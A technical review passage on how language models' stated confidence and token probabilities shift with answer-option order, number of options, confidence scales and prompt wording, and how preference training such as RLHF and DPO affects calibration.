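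Reordering the answer options can change the probabilities a model assigns to them. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option without writing a reply. On 30 examples from the TREC dataset, reordering the options shifted an average of 17 percentage points of probability between options and changed the most probable option in 20% of comparisons. On two other datasets, it shifted 6 or 7 points and changed the most probable option in about 6% of comparisons.

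### Two ways to correct for order

The simplest correction is to ask the question in every rotation and average each option's probabilities. In the example, this gives W 39%, which is close to the evidence, and the answer no longer depends on the order. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging made their models' distributions much flatter, as the example suggests it would when the favoured slot had inflated the leading option. Averaging requires asking the model four times as many questions with four options, or ten times as many with ten.

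Their method PriDe, which needs less computation, estimates the preference for each letter and divides it out. For a small sample of questions, often 5%, researchers average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Each option appears once under each letter, so the evidence contributes equally to all the averages, and they differ only because of the preference. In the example, the estimated preference is 40% for A and 20% for each other letter. In the last row of rotations, the correction halves X's 52% to 26%, and rescaling the four numbers to total 100% recovers 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%.

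PriDe works perfectly in this example because the preference is the same for every question. Ok and colleagues found that in real models, dividing out an estimated preference made letter choices more even but removed almost none of the flips. The correction should have removed any flips caused by a fixed preference for each letter, so most flips must come from something that varies between questions, such as how particular options read next to each other.

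Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, also found a small role for fixed preferences. They built a statistical model of the probabilities that 189 language models gave to the answer letters on 31,554 questions. It predicted the chosen option in 70.7% of cases with a term for position preference and 70.6% without it. This difference may understate the effect, because another term, for guessing on difficult questions, also lets each language model favour certain positions. The researchers also did not rotate the options, so the statistical model would have attributed a position preference shared by all the language models to the options themselves.

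Ok and colleagues were more successful at reducing flips by multiplying each option's probabilities in one order and its reverse, then choosing the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips, though partly by making models settle on the same wrong answer in every order. The product can be used to pick an answer but should not be used as the confidence in it. Given the evidence above, a model unaffected by option order would get products of 0.16, 0.1225, 0.0225 and 0.01. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these give W a probability of 51% instead of 40%, because multiplying treats two readings of the same question as independent evidence.

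Researchers can also count how often the model chooses each option across different orders. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) used this count, over all six orders of three options, to measure uncertainty in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* An option that the model chooses whatever its position is more likely to be correct, so the count helps with discrimination, but it is not a calibrated probability. In the example, the model chooses W in three of the four orders, which would suggest 75% confidence in an answer that is right 40% of the time.

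### Whether stated confidence moves with order

These results all concern letter probabilities, and the text that a model writes may behave differently. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared models' written answers with their highest-probability letters and found that the written answers were more robust to reordering when the two disagreed. Stated confidence may therefore not shift as much as the probabilities in the table.

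Direct tests of stated confidence seem to be rare. In one, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state the confidence that a simple classifier had read from a reasoning model's activations. They then asked multiple-choice questions with the options shuffled. They report that the trained model's stated confidence depended only half as much on the order, so order can affect the confidence a model states.

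Overconfidence on questions where the answer changes with the order of the options would not be enough to show that order affects confidence. Suppose a model picks W in one order and X in another, and states 85% both times. At most one of those answers is right, so its accuracy over the two is at most 50%, and it is overconfident by at least 35 points. But its stated confidence was the same in both orders, and it may state 85% for every question.

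The finding by Xi and colleagues supports the first step of the claim, that format distorts stated confidence, but a halving does not show how large the original effect was. A more direct test would put the same answer in each slot in turn, keep the wording fixed, and ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct. Any difference in average stated confidence between slots would be a format artifact. Repeating the test with shuffled letters would separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position.

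### Adding and removing options

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked six models 4,326 short factual questions, once as open questions and once with four answer options, one of them correct. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all six when the questions included options, from 0.450 to 0.037 for GPT-4o and from 0.750 to 0.320 for GPT-4o mini.

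The paper does not report average confidence, so the table gives its upper limit, which is accuracy plus ECE. Average confidence equals this limit if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, as these models roughly were on the open questions.

| Model | Accuracy, open | Accuracy, four options | Confidence limit, open | Confidence limit, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 80% | 77% |
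| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 47% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 45% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 44% | 86% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 46% | 85% | 82% |

Accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, while the limit on confidence stayed the same or fell slightly. The open figures are approximate, because the models declined some questions, which ECE may or may not count. The likeliest explanation is that the models stated about 80% confidence in both formats, and that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards that figure. The prompts may have encouraged similar confidence in both formats, since both showed the same six example scores, four of them between 66 and 91.

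The probabilities that a model assigns to answer letters respond more sensibly to the number of options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that as the number of options grew, predictions based on these probabilities became less certain, but reordering the options changed the answer more often. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) also found that sensitivity to order grew with the number of options.

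The content of the extra options matters as well as their number. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had GPT-4 rank the five options of each commonsense question, then kept only its top two. The accuracy expected from random guessing rose from 20% to 50%, but GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.3% to 84.2%. A coherent model's confidence should also hardly change, because the removed options had little probability. Recording stated confidence in this experiment would show whether models have the partition dependence found in people, who shift their estimates towards an equal probability for each listed option.

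The options themselves can also reveal the correct answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed the questions from legal exams and showed models only the four options, and the models recognised some of the correct ones. Averaging over all four positions of the correct option changed the scores by no more than 2.2 points, so a preference for one position does not explain the result. On questions like these, an informed guess among k options has a greater than 1/k chance of being correct.

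Having fewer options did not consistently improve GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, gave it the same questions with four, three or two options and measured confidence from token probabilities. Going from four options to two lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.280 on school science questions, raised it from 0.317 to 0.427 on Chinese exam questions, and made little difference on two other sets. But the correct answer was always last, so going from four options to two also moved it from D to B. That move could itself have affected the results, since in Zheng and colleagues' tests the same family of models was 7.6 points more accurate when the correct answer was B than when it was D.

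Replacing an option with "none of the above" also changes the task, because a model must judge every other option wrong to choose it, whereas an ordinary question only requires finding the best option. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that this replacement made both accuracy and calibration worse, as measured by token probabilities. However, it makes the chance floor apply more strictly, because a respondent who suspects that the right answer is missing can now assign probability to that possibility.

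Averages near 80% don't show whether models ever state less than the floor in single replies. Chhikara's prompt with four options would allow a fair test. It guarantees that one option is correct and accepts any number from 0 to 100, so a coherent model should never state less than 25% for its choice. The paper mentions replies between 20% and 40%, but it groups them in steps of 10 points, which puts 22% and 28% together. Counting the replies below 25% would show whether these models ever go below the floor.

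### Why a four-option benchmark and a ten-option one are hard to compare

Comparing a model's confidence on MMLU and MMLU-Pro doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options, because the difficulty of the questions changes too. MMLU has four options per question, and its successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten. As Lelièvre and colleagues point out, MMLU-Pro also has harder questions, more of which require reasoning.

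Suppose a model always states 80%, knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test, and guesses the rest. It gets 60% + 40%/4 = 70% right and is overconfident by 10 points. On a ten-option test where it knows only 40% of the answers, it gets 40% + 60%/10 = 46% right and is overconfident by 34 points. If the original questions had ten options, it would get 60% + 40%/10 = 64% right and be overconfident by 16 points. So 6 of the 24 extra points come from adding options, and the other 18 come from the harder questions.

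A fairer experiment would start with the ten-option questions and remove six wrong options at random from each. The accuracy expected from random guessing would rise from 10% to 25% while the questions stayed the same. Rotating the remaining options would keep the correct answer from moving into a position the model tends to choose, and recording the stated confidence for every reply would show whether confidence changes when guessing becomes easier.

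## How the scale and wording of the question change the report

Some models state about 80% confidence whether or not they see answer options, which suggests that they favor certain numbers as well as certain answers. Most prompts ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use only a few of the 101 whole numbers in that range. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU questions, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini stated exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

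Most of the numbers that models favour are multiples of five. On the usual scale, multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of reports, and they still made up at least 68% when Dai and Wang set unusual limits such as 0 to 73 or 14 to 86. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but models chose them 58% to 68% of the time. Between 9% and 21% of reports fell clearly outside that scale.

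Other models show the same pattern. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used eight different confidence values on one dataset, and that over half of its reports were exactly 95. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small open models 524 trivia questions. On average, 92% of their confidence reports were 95 or higher.

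Rounding to the nearest multiple of five changes a stated confidence by at most 2.5 points, so it cannot explain overconfidence of 15 or 20 points. Bunching at the top of the scale does more harm, because right and wrong answers get the same stated confidence.

### Fewer steps on the scale

Dai and Wang repeated their questions with five scales and added a seventh model, Llama 3 8B. They measured discrimination with meta-d′, which comes from signal detection theory. They rescaled every report to run from 0 to 1 and counted reports above a cut-off, either 0.9 or 0.95, as high confidence. If H is the share of correct answers with high confidence and F is the share of incorrect answers with high confidence, then

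meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If 84% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. If the two shares are equal, it is zero.

| Scale | Average meta-d′, seven models | Average ECE, six main models |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.10 |
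| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.13 |

All seven models had their highest meta-d′ on the 0–20 scale. Its 21 values correspond to the multiples of five that models mostly use on the 0–100 scale, but models spread their reports over more of these values on the 0–20 scale. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's reports were about as varied as if it had used seven numbers equally often, compared with three on the 0–100 scale.

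The cut-off for high confidence may partly explain why the coarser scales scored badly. A model that is 95% sure has to choose between 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale, and only 10 counts as high confidence. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 does not have this problem, because 19 out of 20 and 95 out of 100 fall on the same side of the cut-off.

The improvement in calibration is less certain. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the 0–20 scale lowered ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 when the bins had equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each bin held the same number of answers. For Llama 4 Maverick, ECE fell by 0.033 with equal-width bins and by 0.003 with equal-count bins. A scale with fewer steps seems to help models separate right answers from wrong ones, but there is little evidence that it makes them less overconfident.

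### A scale that starts at 60

Dai and Wang also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. Starting the scale at 20 made no significant difference. Starting it at 60 lowered meta-d′ for every model (from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2), and reports bunched near the top. They conclude that models adapt only partly to the bounds of a scale.

A scale from 60 to 100 resembles a half-range question, except that the prompt defined 60 as "no confidence at all" rather than as the chance of guessing correctly. The model therefore has to convert its belief to this scale. If 60 stands for 0% and 100 for certainty, a belief of 50% becomes 80 and a belief of 95% becomes 98. A model that writes 95 because it believes it has a 95% chance of being right has overlooked the label but reported its belief accurately. Dai and Wang's rescaling then converts its report to (95 − 60)/40, or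 87.5%.

The rescaling also changes which reports count as high confidence. A threshold of 0.9 falls at 90 on the usual scale and at 96 on the one that starts at 60, so a report of 95 is high confidence on the first scale but low on the second. A model that gave the same numbers on both scales could therefore get a different meta-d′, but its AUROC would not change.

The models did not write the same numbers on both scales, however. Dai and Wang measured how much of each scale the middle 90% of reports covered. For GPT-5.2, this was 12.4 points on the 100-point scale (12.4%) and 2.9 points on the 40-point scale (7.2%). The reports would still have covered about 12 points if the model had ignored the new limit, and about 5 if it had rescaled them correctly. The other five models also crowded their reports more tightly than either behavior would produce, so the models respond to the bounds but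 adjust to them poorly.

This finding is about translating to an arbitrary scale, so it doesn't show whether models respect the chance floor, or whether they state higher confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%, as students did in Ronis and Yates's study. To find out, researchers could ask two-option questions, label the bottom of the scale "a pure guess" and compare the numbers without rescaling them.

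### Numbers, labels and the chance to pass

If a model has a definite level of confidence in each answer, the order in which it ranks its answers by confidence should at least be similar however it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using five small Qwen models and questions about facts and mathematics. They asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, to choose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to decide whether to answer or pass. For that decision, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero.

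The rank correlation was +0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and decisions, and +0.25 between labels and decisions. The researchers had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.60 would count as evidence against a stable level of confidence.

The numbers had little chance of passing this test, because 87% of them were 90 or higher. Suppose a model has a single, fixed ranking of 100 questions. Asked for a number, it states 95 for the top 97 questions and 60 for the other three. Given the chance to pass, it answers the top 50 and passes on the rest. The two sets of replies never contradict each other, but their correlation is only

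(0.50 − 0.97 × 0.50) / √(0.97 × 0.03 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.18

If the model stated 95 for 88 questions and answered 70, the correlation would be 0.56, which is still too low to pass.

A ceiling pulls a correlation towards zero but cannot make it negative if both measures rank items the same way. The correlation of −0.07 has a 95% interval from −0.11 to −0.03, so it needs another explanation. If it pools all five models, differences between them could be the cause, since a model that states higher numbers for everything and passes more often would lower the correlation.

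The passes are better evidence of inconsistency than the correlations are. Under this scoring rule, answering gains points on average only if p − 2(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the chance of being right, so p must be above two thirds. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher. A coherent respondent who wanted the most points would have answered all of these questions. Either the stated numbers were too high or the models did not apply the scoring rule.

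Asking for labels can also lower accuracy on the questions themselves. When Cacioli asked for one of ten labels instead of a number, the share of trivia questions that five of the seven models got right fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5%. The label prompt mentioned "the answer above" but did not ask for an answer, so the models may have supplied only a label.

### Several answers or several estimates

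A prompt can also make a model consider alternatives by asking for more than one answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews the early results, which were mixed. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower on two sets of questions, but higher on a third, when it gave four guesses with probabilities instead of one. In the same year, Xiong and colleagues found that asking for several guesses reduced calibration error. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, models wrote out a full probability distribution, which improved calibration on several datasets but made it worse for a small Qwen model on olympiad mathematics.

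When a model lists alternative answers, the probabilities it gives them may be inconsistent. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have a model write competing answers and state its confidence in each. The total can exceed 100%, especially when the model is uncertain, and their method then divides the original confidence by the total.

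Suppose a model gives 90% to absinthe being a liqueur, 50% to its being a precious stone and 40% to its being an island. These add up to 180%, so dividing by the total lowers its confidence in the liqueur to 50%. If it had given the stone and the island 5% each, the total would have been 100% and its confidence in the liqueur would have stayed at 90%. Because the correction can separate answers that started with the same confidence, it can improve discrimination as well as lower average confidence. Dividing by the total assumes that only one answer can be right, so the method also has to allow for answers that overlap, such as two wordings of the same answer.

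In Jhang's own experiment, models read a short description of a scene and judged how likely a statement about it was to be true. They then judged it again with an added sentence that made the statement more or less likely. One format asked for a single estimate, and the other asked for five estimates, each with a weight, which Jhang combined into a weighted average.

In all 15 setups tested, fewer replies were extreme (5% or below, or 95% or above) with five estimates than with one. The share of extreme replies fell from 30% to 4% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 14% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But the new sentence also had less effect. It moved Qwen3-8B's probability in the expected direction by 18.6 points with one estimate and 10.7 with five, and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 25.3 and 22.8 points.

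Averaging alone can make replies less extreme. If a model gives estimates of 98%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, the weighted average is 86%, although 98% has the highest weight. When Jhang used only the estimate with the highest weight, Qwen3-8B's probability moved by 14.0 points, so averaging accounts for part of the loss. The scenes have no known correct probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which format is better calibrated.

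### Hearsay, spelling and reversed labels

Jhang also introduced the new sentence in two ways, with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". The second wording reduced the sentence's effect by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 setups. An anonymous remark may be false, so a coherent reader should give it less weight. Because the wording changes the evidence, the smaller effect is not a format artifact.

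Movement in the wrong direction is harder to justify, and it became more common in several models. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of such moves rose from 9.2% to 11.7%.

Models can report different confidence in two spellings of an answer even when both are correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models ready-made answers to trivia questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. Confidence was 11.4 points higher for the dataset's main version of an answer than for the first alternative on its list, perhaps because models usually write the main version themselves. That gap is about twice the 5.6-point gap between correct answers and plausible wrong answers from another model, measured across four sets of questions.

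Asking for the chance of being wrong instead of right made no difference to people in the experiment by Sniezek and colleagues. Dai and Wang ran a related test on GPT-5.2 with MMLU questions, reversing the scale's labels so that the bottom meant certainty and the top meant no confidence. The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by a measure of performance on the task, fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. It would have been negative if the model had still given high numbers to its best answers after the reversal.

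The M-ratio does not show whether the average level of confidence changed. A more direct test would be to ask a model in one chat for the chance that its answer is right, and in another for the chance that the same answer is wrong. The two numbers should add up to 100%, but a model that habitually writes 95 would give a total of 190%.

### Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Researchers often ask whether a model's stated confidence is better or worse than its token probabilities, but the answer depends on how they measure those probabilities. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. One version had only the question, and the other had the original prompt, which asked for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

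| Measure of confidence | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probabilities after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones better than token probabilities do in one version and worse in the other. Token probabilities have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) in both versions, but the errors are in opposite directions. Average token confidence was 15% after the question alone, usually below the model's accuracy, and 73% after the original prompt, always above it.

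Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction to answer briefly. A model that sees only a question may be about to write a full sentence, so it can assign a low probability to a correct short answer even when it would include that answer in the sentence. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72, and also asking for a probability did not raise it further.

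When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, the text before the answer mattered much less for four of the five. Results based on the probabilities of option letters are therefore safer to rely on than those based on free answers.

How researchers score a reported confidence can matter as much as how they ask for it. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared methods by how accuracy rises as a model withholds its least confident answers. When many answers share the same confidence, this curve has only a few points, and researchers have to decide how to connect them. Switching from steps to straight lines moved one method from worst to best.

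### Whether one signal lies behind every format

A model's underlying confidence could be stable across formats, with each format only shifting the stated numbers up or down and leaving AUROC unchanged. Some evidence fits this view. Starting the scale at 20 instead of 0 hardly affected discrimination, and in *Beyond 0–100*, AUROC on the usual scale was between 0.74 and 0.88 even though each model used only a few numbers.

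Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether stated confidence is stable by using ten wordings of the instruction to answer. On two sets of questions, the confidence that 11 models stated typically varied by only 1 or 2 points between answers with the same meaning. But answers with different meanings differed in confidence by only 3 to 7 points more than answers with the same meaning, compared with 18 to 25 points for P(True). A model that wrote 95 after every answer would appear perfectly stable, so stable stated confidence is not evidence that the model's judgment is stable.

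A model can also have useful information that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that 97.7% of Gemma 3 4B's confidence reports on trivia questions were near the top of the scale, and that the reports had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token reached 0.701, and simple classifiers that used the model's activations reached 0.62 to 0.84. Merdjanovska and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail by weighting each possible digit of the confidence report by its token probability, which improved the choice of answers to withhold.

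The evidence for a stable signal inside the model is therefore stronger than the evidence that its stated confidence is stable. Researchers can correct for a format that only adds ten points to every number by subtracting ten. But if a format leads a model to write 95 for both a right answer and a wrong one, no adjustment of that number can distinguish the two answers.

Nearly all the models in these experiments had already been fully trained as assistants. Their tendency to give numbers near 100 could come from the scale, the pretraining text or later training, and changing the prompt cannot show which.

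## Calibration before and after preference training

Testing a model before and after a stage of training can show where its high confidence comes from, which changing the prompt cannot. In the best-known case, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions was worse after post-training (all the training that follows pretraining). Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this a universal problem for models trained on preferences, although they also found that the official release of Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration.

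Comparisons of calibration before and after preference training are relevant to the third step of the claim, that training spreads overconfidence. Most measure token probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about the confidence that models state in their answers.

### What a temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2022, in models that they had trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models' probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed them on three different tests. It uses the temperature T, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities when it is above 1:

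adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of the same power over all options)

The researchers used a temperature of 2.5 for all three tests. Suppose a base model gives four options 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and RLHF in effect raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales the results. The options then get about 80%, 14%, 4% and 1%. A temperature of 2.5 reverses this exactly. The leading option stays the same throughout, so accuracy does not change.

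If a single temperature corrects a model's calibration, RLHF must have exaggerated the differences between the probabilities the model assigns to the answers without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

Later results suggest they were right to worry. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF generally made Llama 70B's token probabilities worse at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. Adjusting the temperature can do little to fix this. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of four open models trained with RLHF or DPO, using a mixture of exam, medical and science questions. They then tested the models on more questions from the same mixture and on a new set of school science questions.

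| Model | ECE, same mixture | After adjustment | ECE, new set | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

The temperature adjustment removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error on the familiar mixture. On the new set it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo, so the right temperature for one kind of question can be wrong for another. Xiao and colleagues picked these models for their poor calibration, so they are worse calibrated than average.

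*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this unevenness with a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. The paper reports improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to correct a post-trained model's, without needing the correct answers. The method cut ECE from 0.252 to 0.054 on medical exam questions for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Using the confidence of Google's small Gemma 3 12B, it cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. Much of GPT-4o's miscalibration was therefore regular enough to correct with an unrelated model.

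None of this corrects how a model expresses confidence in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that even at the maximum temperature, models were still more likely to use phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken it.

### Base models and their released versions

Temperature scaling can correct a model's calibration without showing which part of post-training harmed it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated two possible causes, the training and the chat template. They gave MMLU questions to six base models as plain text, then to their instruction-tuned versions both as plain text and inside the chat template. The table shows average ECE, calculated from the paper's scores for each model.

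| Measure of confidence | Base model | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated label | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

For answer letters, instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7. The template added another 2.7 points of ECE and 1.1 points of accuracy. The increase in ECE from tuning varied widely between models. It was about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 32 for Gemma 3 4B.

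The first row, for answer letters, should not be compared with the others because it seems to score only the model's chosen answer, although the paper describes scoring all four options throughout. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right in the chat template. If it had put all its probability on its chosen letter every time, its Brier score would be 0.21 with all four options counted and 0.42 with only the chosen one counted. The paper reports 0.416. If the row does score only the chosen answer, it is comparable with the figures from Xiao and colleagues.

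The template's effect is less certain than that of training, because the prompt's wording changed along with the template. The plain prompt introduces a question and its answer, while the chat prompt tells the model to answer. For stated percentages, the template lowered ECE from 0.65 to 0.51 in Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 0.21 to 0.41 in Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the average increase may come from the models' extra confidence in answers that appear in the assistant's turn.

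The rows for stated confidence show that the base models were already far too confident when they gave percentages. The researchers asked about every option, and a quarter of the options are right, so a model that was underconfident about everything could not have an ECE above 0.25. The base models averaged 0.39. Their percentages may be a poor measure of what they know, because a base model has had no training in answering such a request. Still, much of the overconfidence in the released models' percentages was there before post-training, which weakens the common summary that base models are well calibrated and training spoils them.

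### Stated confidence before and after PPO and DPO

The released models in that comparison had gone through every stage of post-training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after preference training alone. They tested Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and again after PPO, and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice common-sense questions, then stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10.

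Before preference training, the models' stated confidence levels were spread over much of the scale. Afterwards, most were near the top. This was true for both PPO and DPO.

Leng and colleagues also ran ordinary PPO on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions. Accuracy generally improved, but stated confidence became less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

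In this run, the researchers had not added any request for confidence to the 20,480 training prompts. The reward model therefore had few stated probabilities to score, if any, and the change must have come mostly from rewards for ordinary responses. This is awkward for the claim under test, which needs the reward to favour a report that the question's format has inflated. A general reward for sounding sure would explain the result better. (Leng and colleagues also found that reward models prefer responses with high confidence scores attached.)

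### Four explanations

Miscalibration may begin with supervised fine-tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tracked calibration through the stages of training and, according to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that instruction tuning and synthetic data were the main causes of miscalibration. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text. If that text consists of confident, correct replies, the model can learn to express confidence without acquiring the knowledge to support it.

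Reward optimisation is the second candidate, and a small calculation shows why it might matter. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a large group of two-option questions, and A is right on 70% of them. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A. Supervised training on the correct answers minimises

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, so this training produces a calibrated model. If the model instead earns one point for each correct answer, its expected reward is

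0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest at p = 1. Always answering A earns the most points, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100% even though A is still right only 70% of the time. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make this argument in general form for PPO and for GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the effect but does not remove it.

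Xiao and colleagues blame a more specific process called preference collapse, in which a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. DPO can produce it even from perfect data. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response W to response L, and the starting model gives both the same probability. DPO fits the raters' split when

β × log(p(W)/p(L)) = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

where β is a setting that controls how far the model may move. With β at 0.1, a common choice, p(W) must be about 4,800 times p(L). A 70% preference among raters has become near-certainty in the model. Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit carries over to answer letters, so that the model piles its probability onto one option whether or not it is correct. Their evidence is that such models are overconfident on multiple-choice questions, which the other explanations also predict.

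The last possibility is that training leaves the model's judgment intact but changes what the letter's probability means. In a base model, a 70% probability for A is a prediction about what comes next in the text. After training for reward, it is how often the model would choose A, and a model that believes A is 70% likely to be correct has good reason to choose it every time. Reading that choice as a belief would make a sensible model look overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a similar incentive in benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

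This would explain why Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence, after rescaling, was generally better calibrated than token probabilities in ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. But the explanation is incomplete, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and Leng and colleagues both found that the calibration of stated confidence also got worse, and a model that writes "95%" is not choosing between answer letters.

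### Calibration over meanings

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by sampling its answers instead of reading letter probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question from a model and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 meant Paris, its confidence was 70%.

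In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using mathematics and factual questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or in a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

Their explanation is that pretraining penalizes this kind of miscalibration. If a model gives its main answer 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate before it starts writing how likely it is to end up with each answer. Step-by-step reasoning breaks this condition, because the answer depends on reasoning the model has not yet written. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were indeed poorly calibrated.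 They were underconfident, since their most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples.

Calibration over meanings did not always persist after post-training, and many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B, which gives one of the clearest views of each stage's effect. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. In this family, most of the loss of calibration came with preference training.

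Xie, Liu and Yao tried to isolate the effect of the training method by training copies of one model, Qwen3 4B, on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. They measured confidence from the probabilities of answer labels or, for open questions, with a version of P(True). Supervised fine-tuning lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

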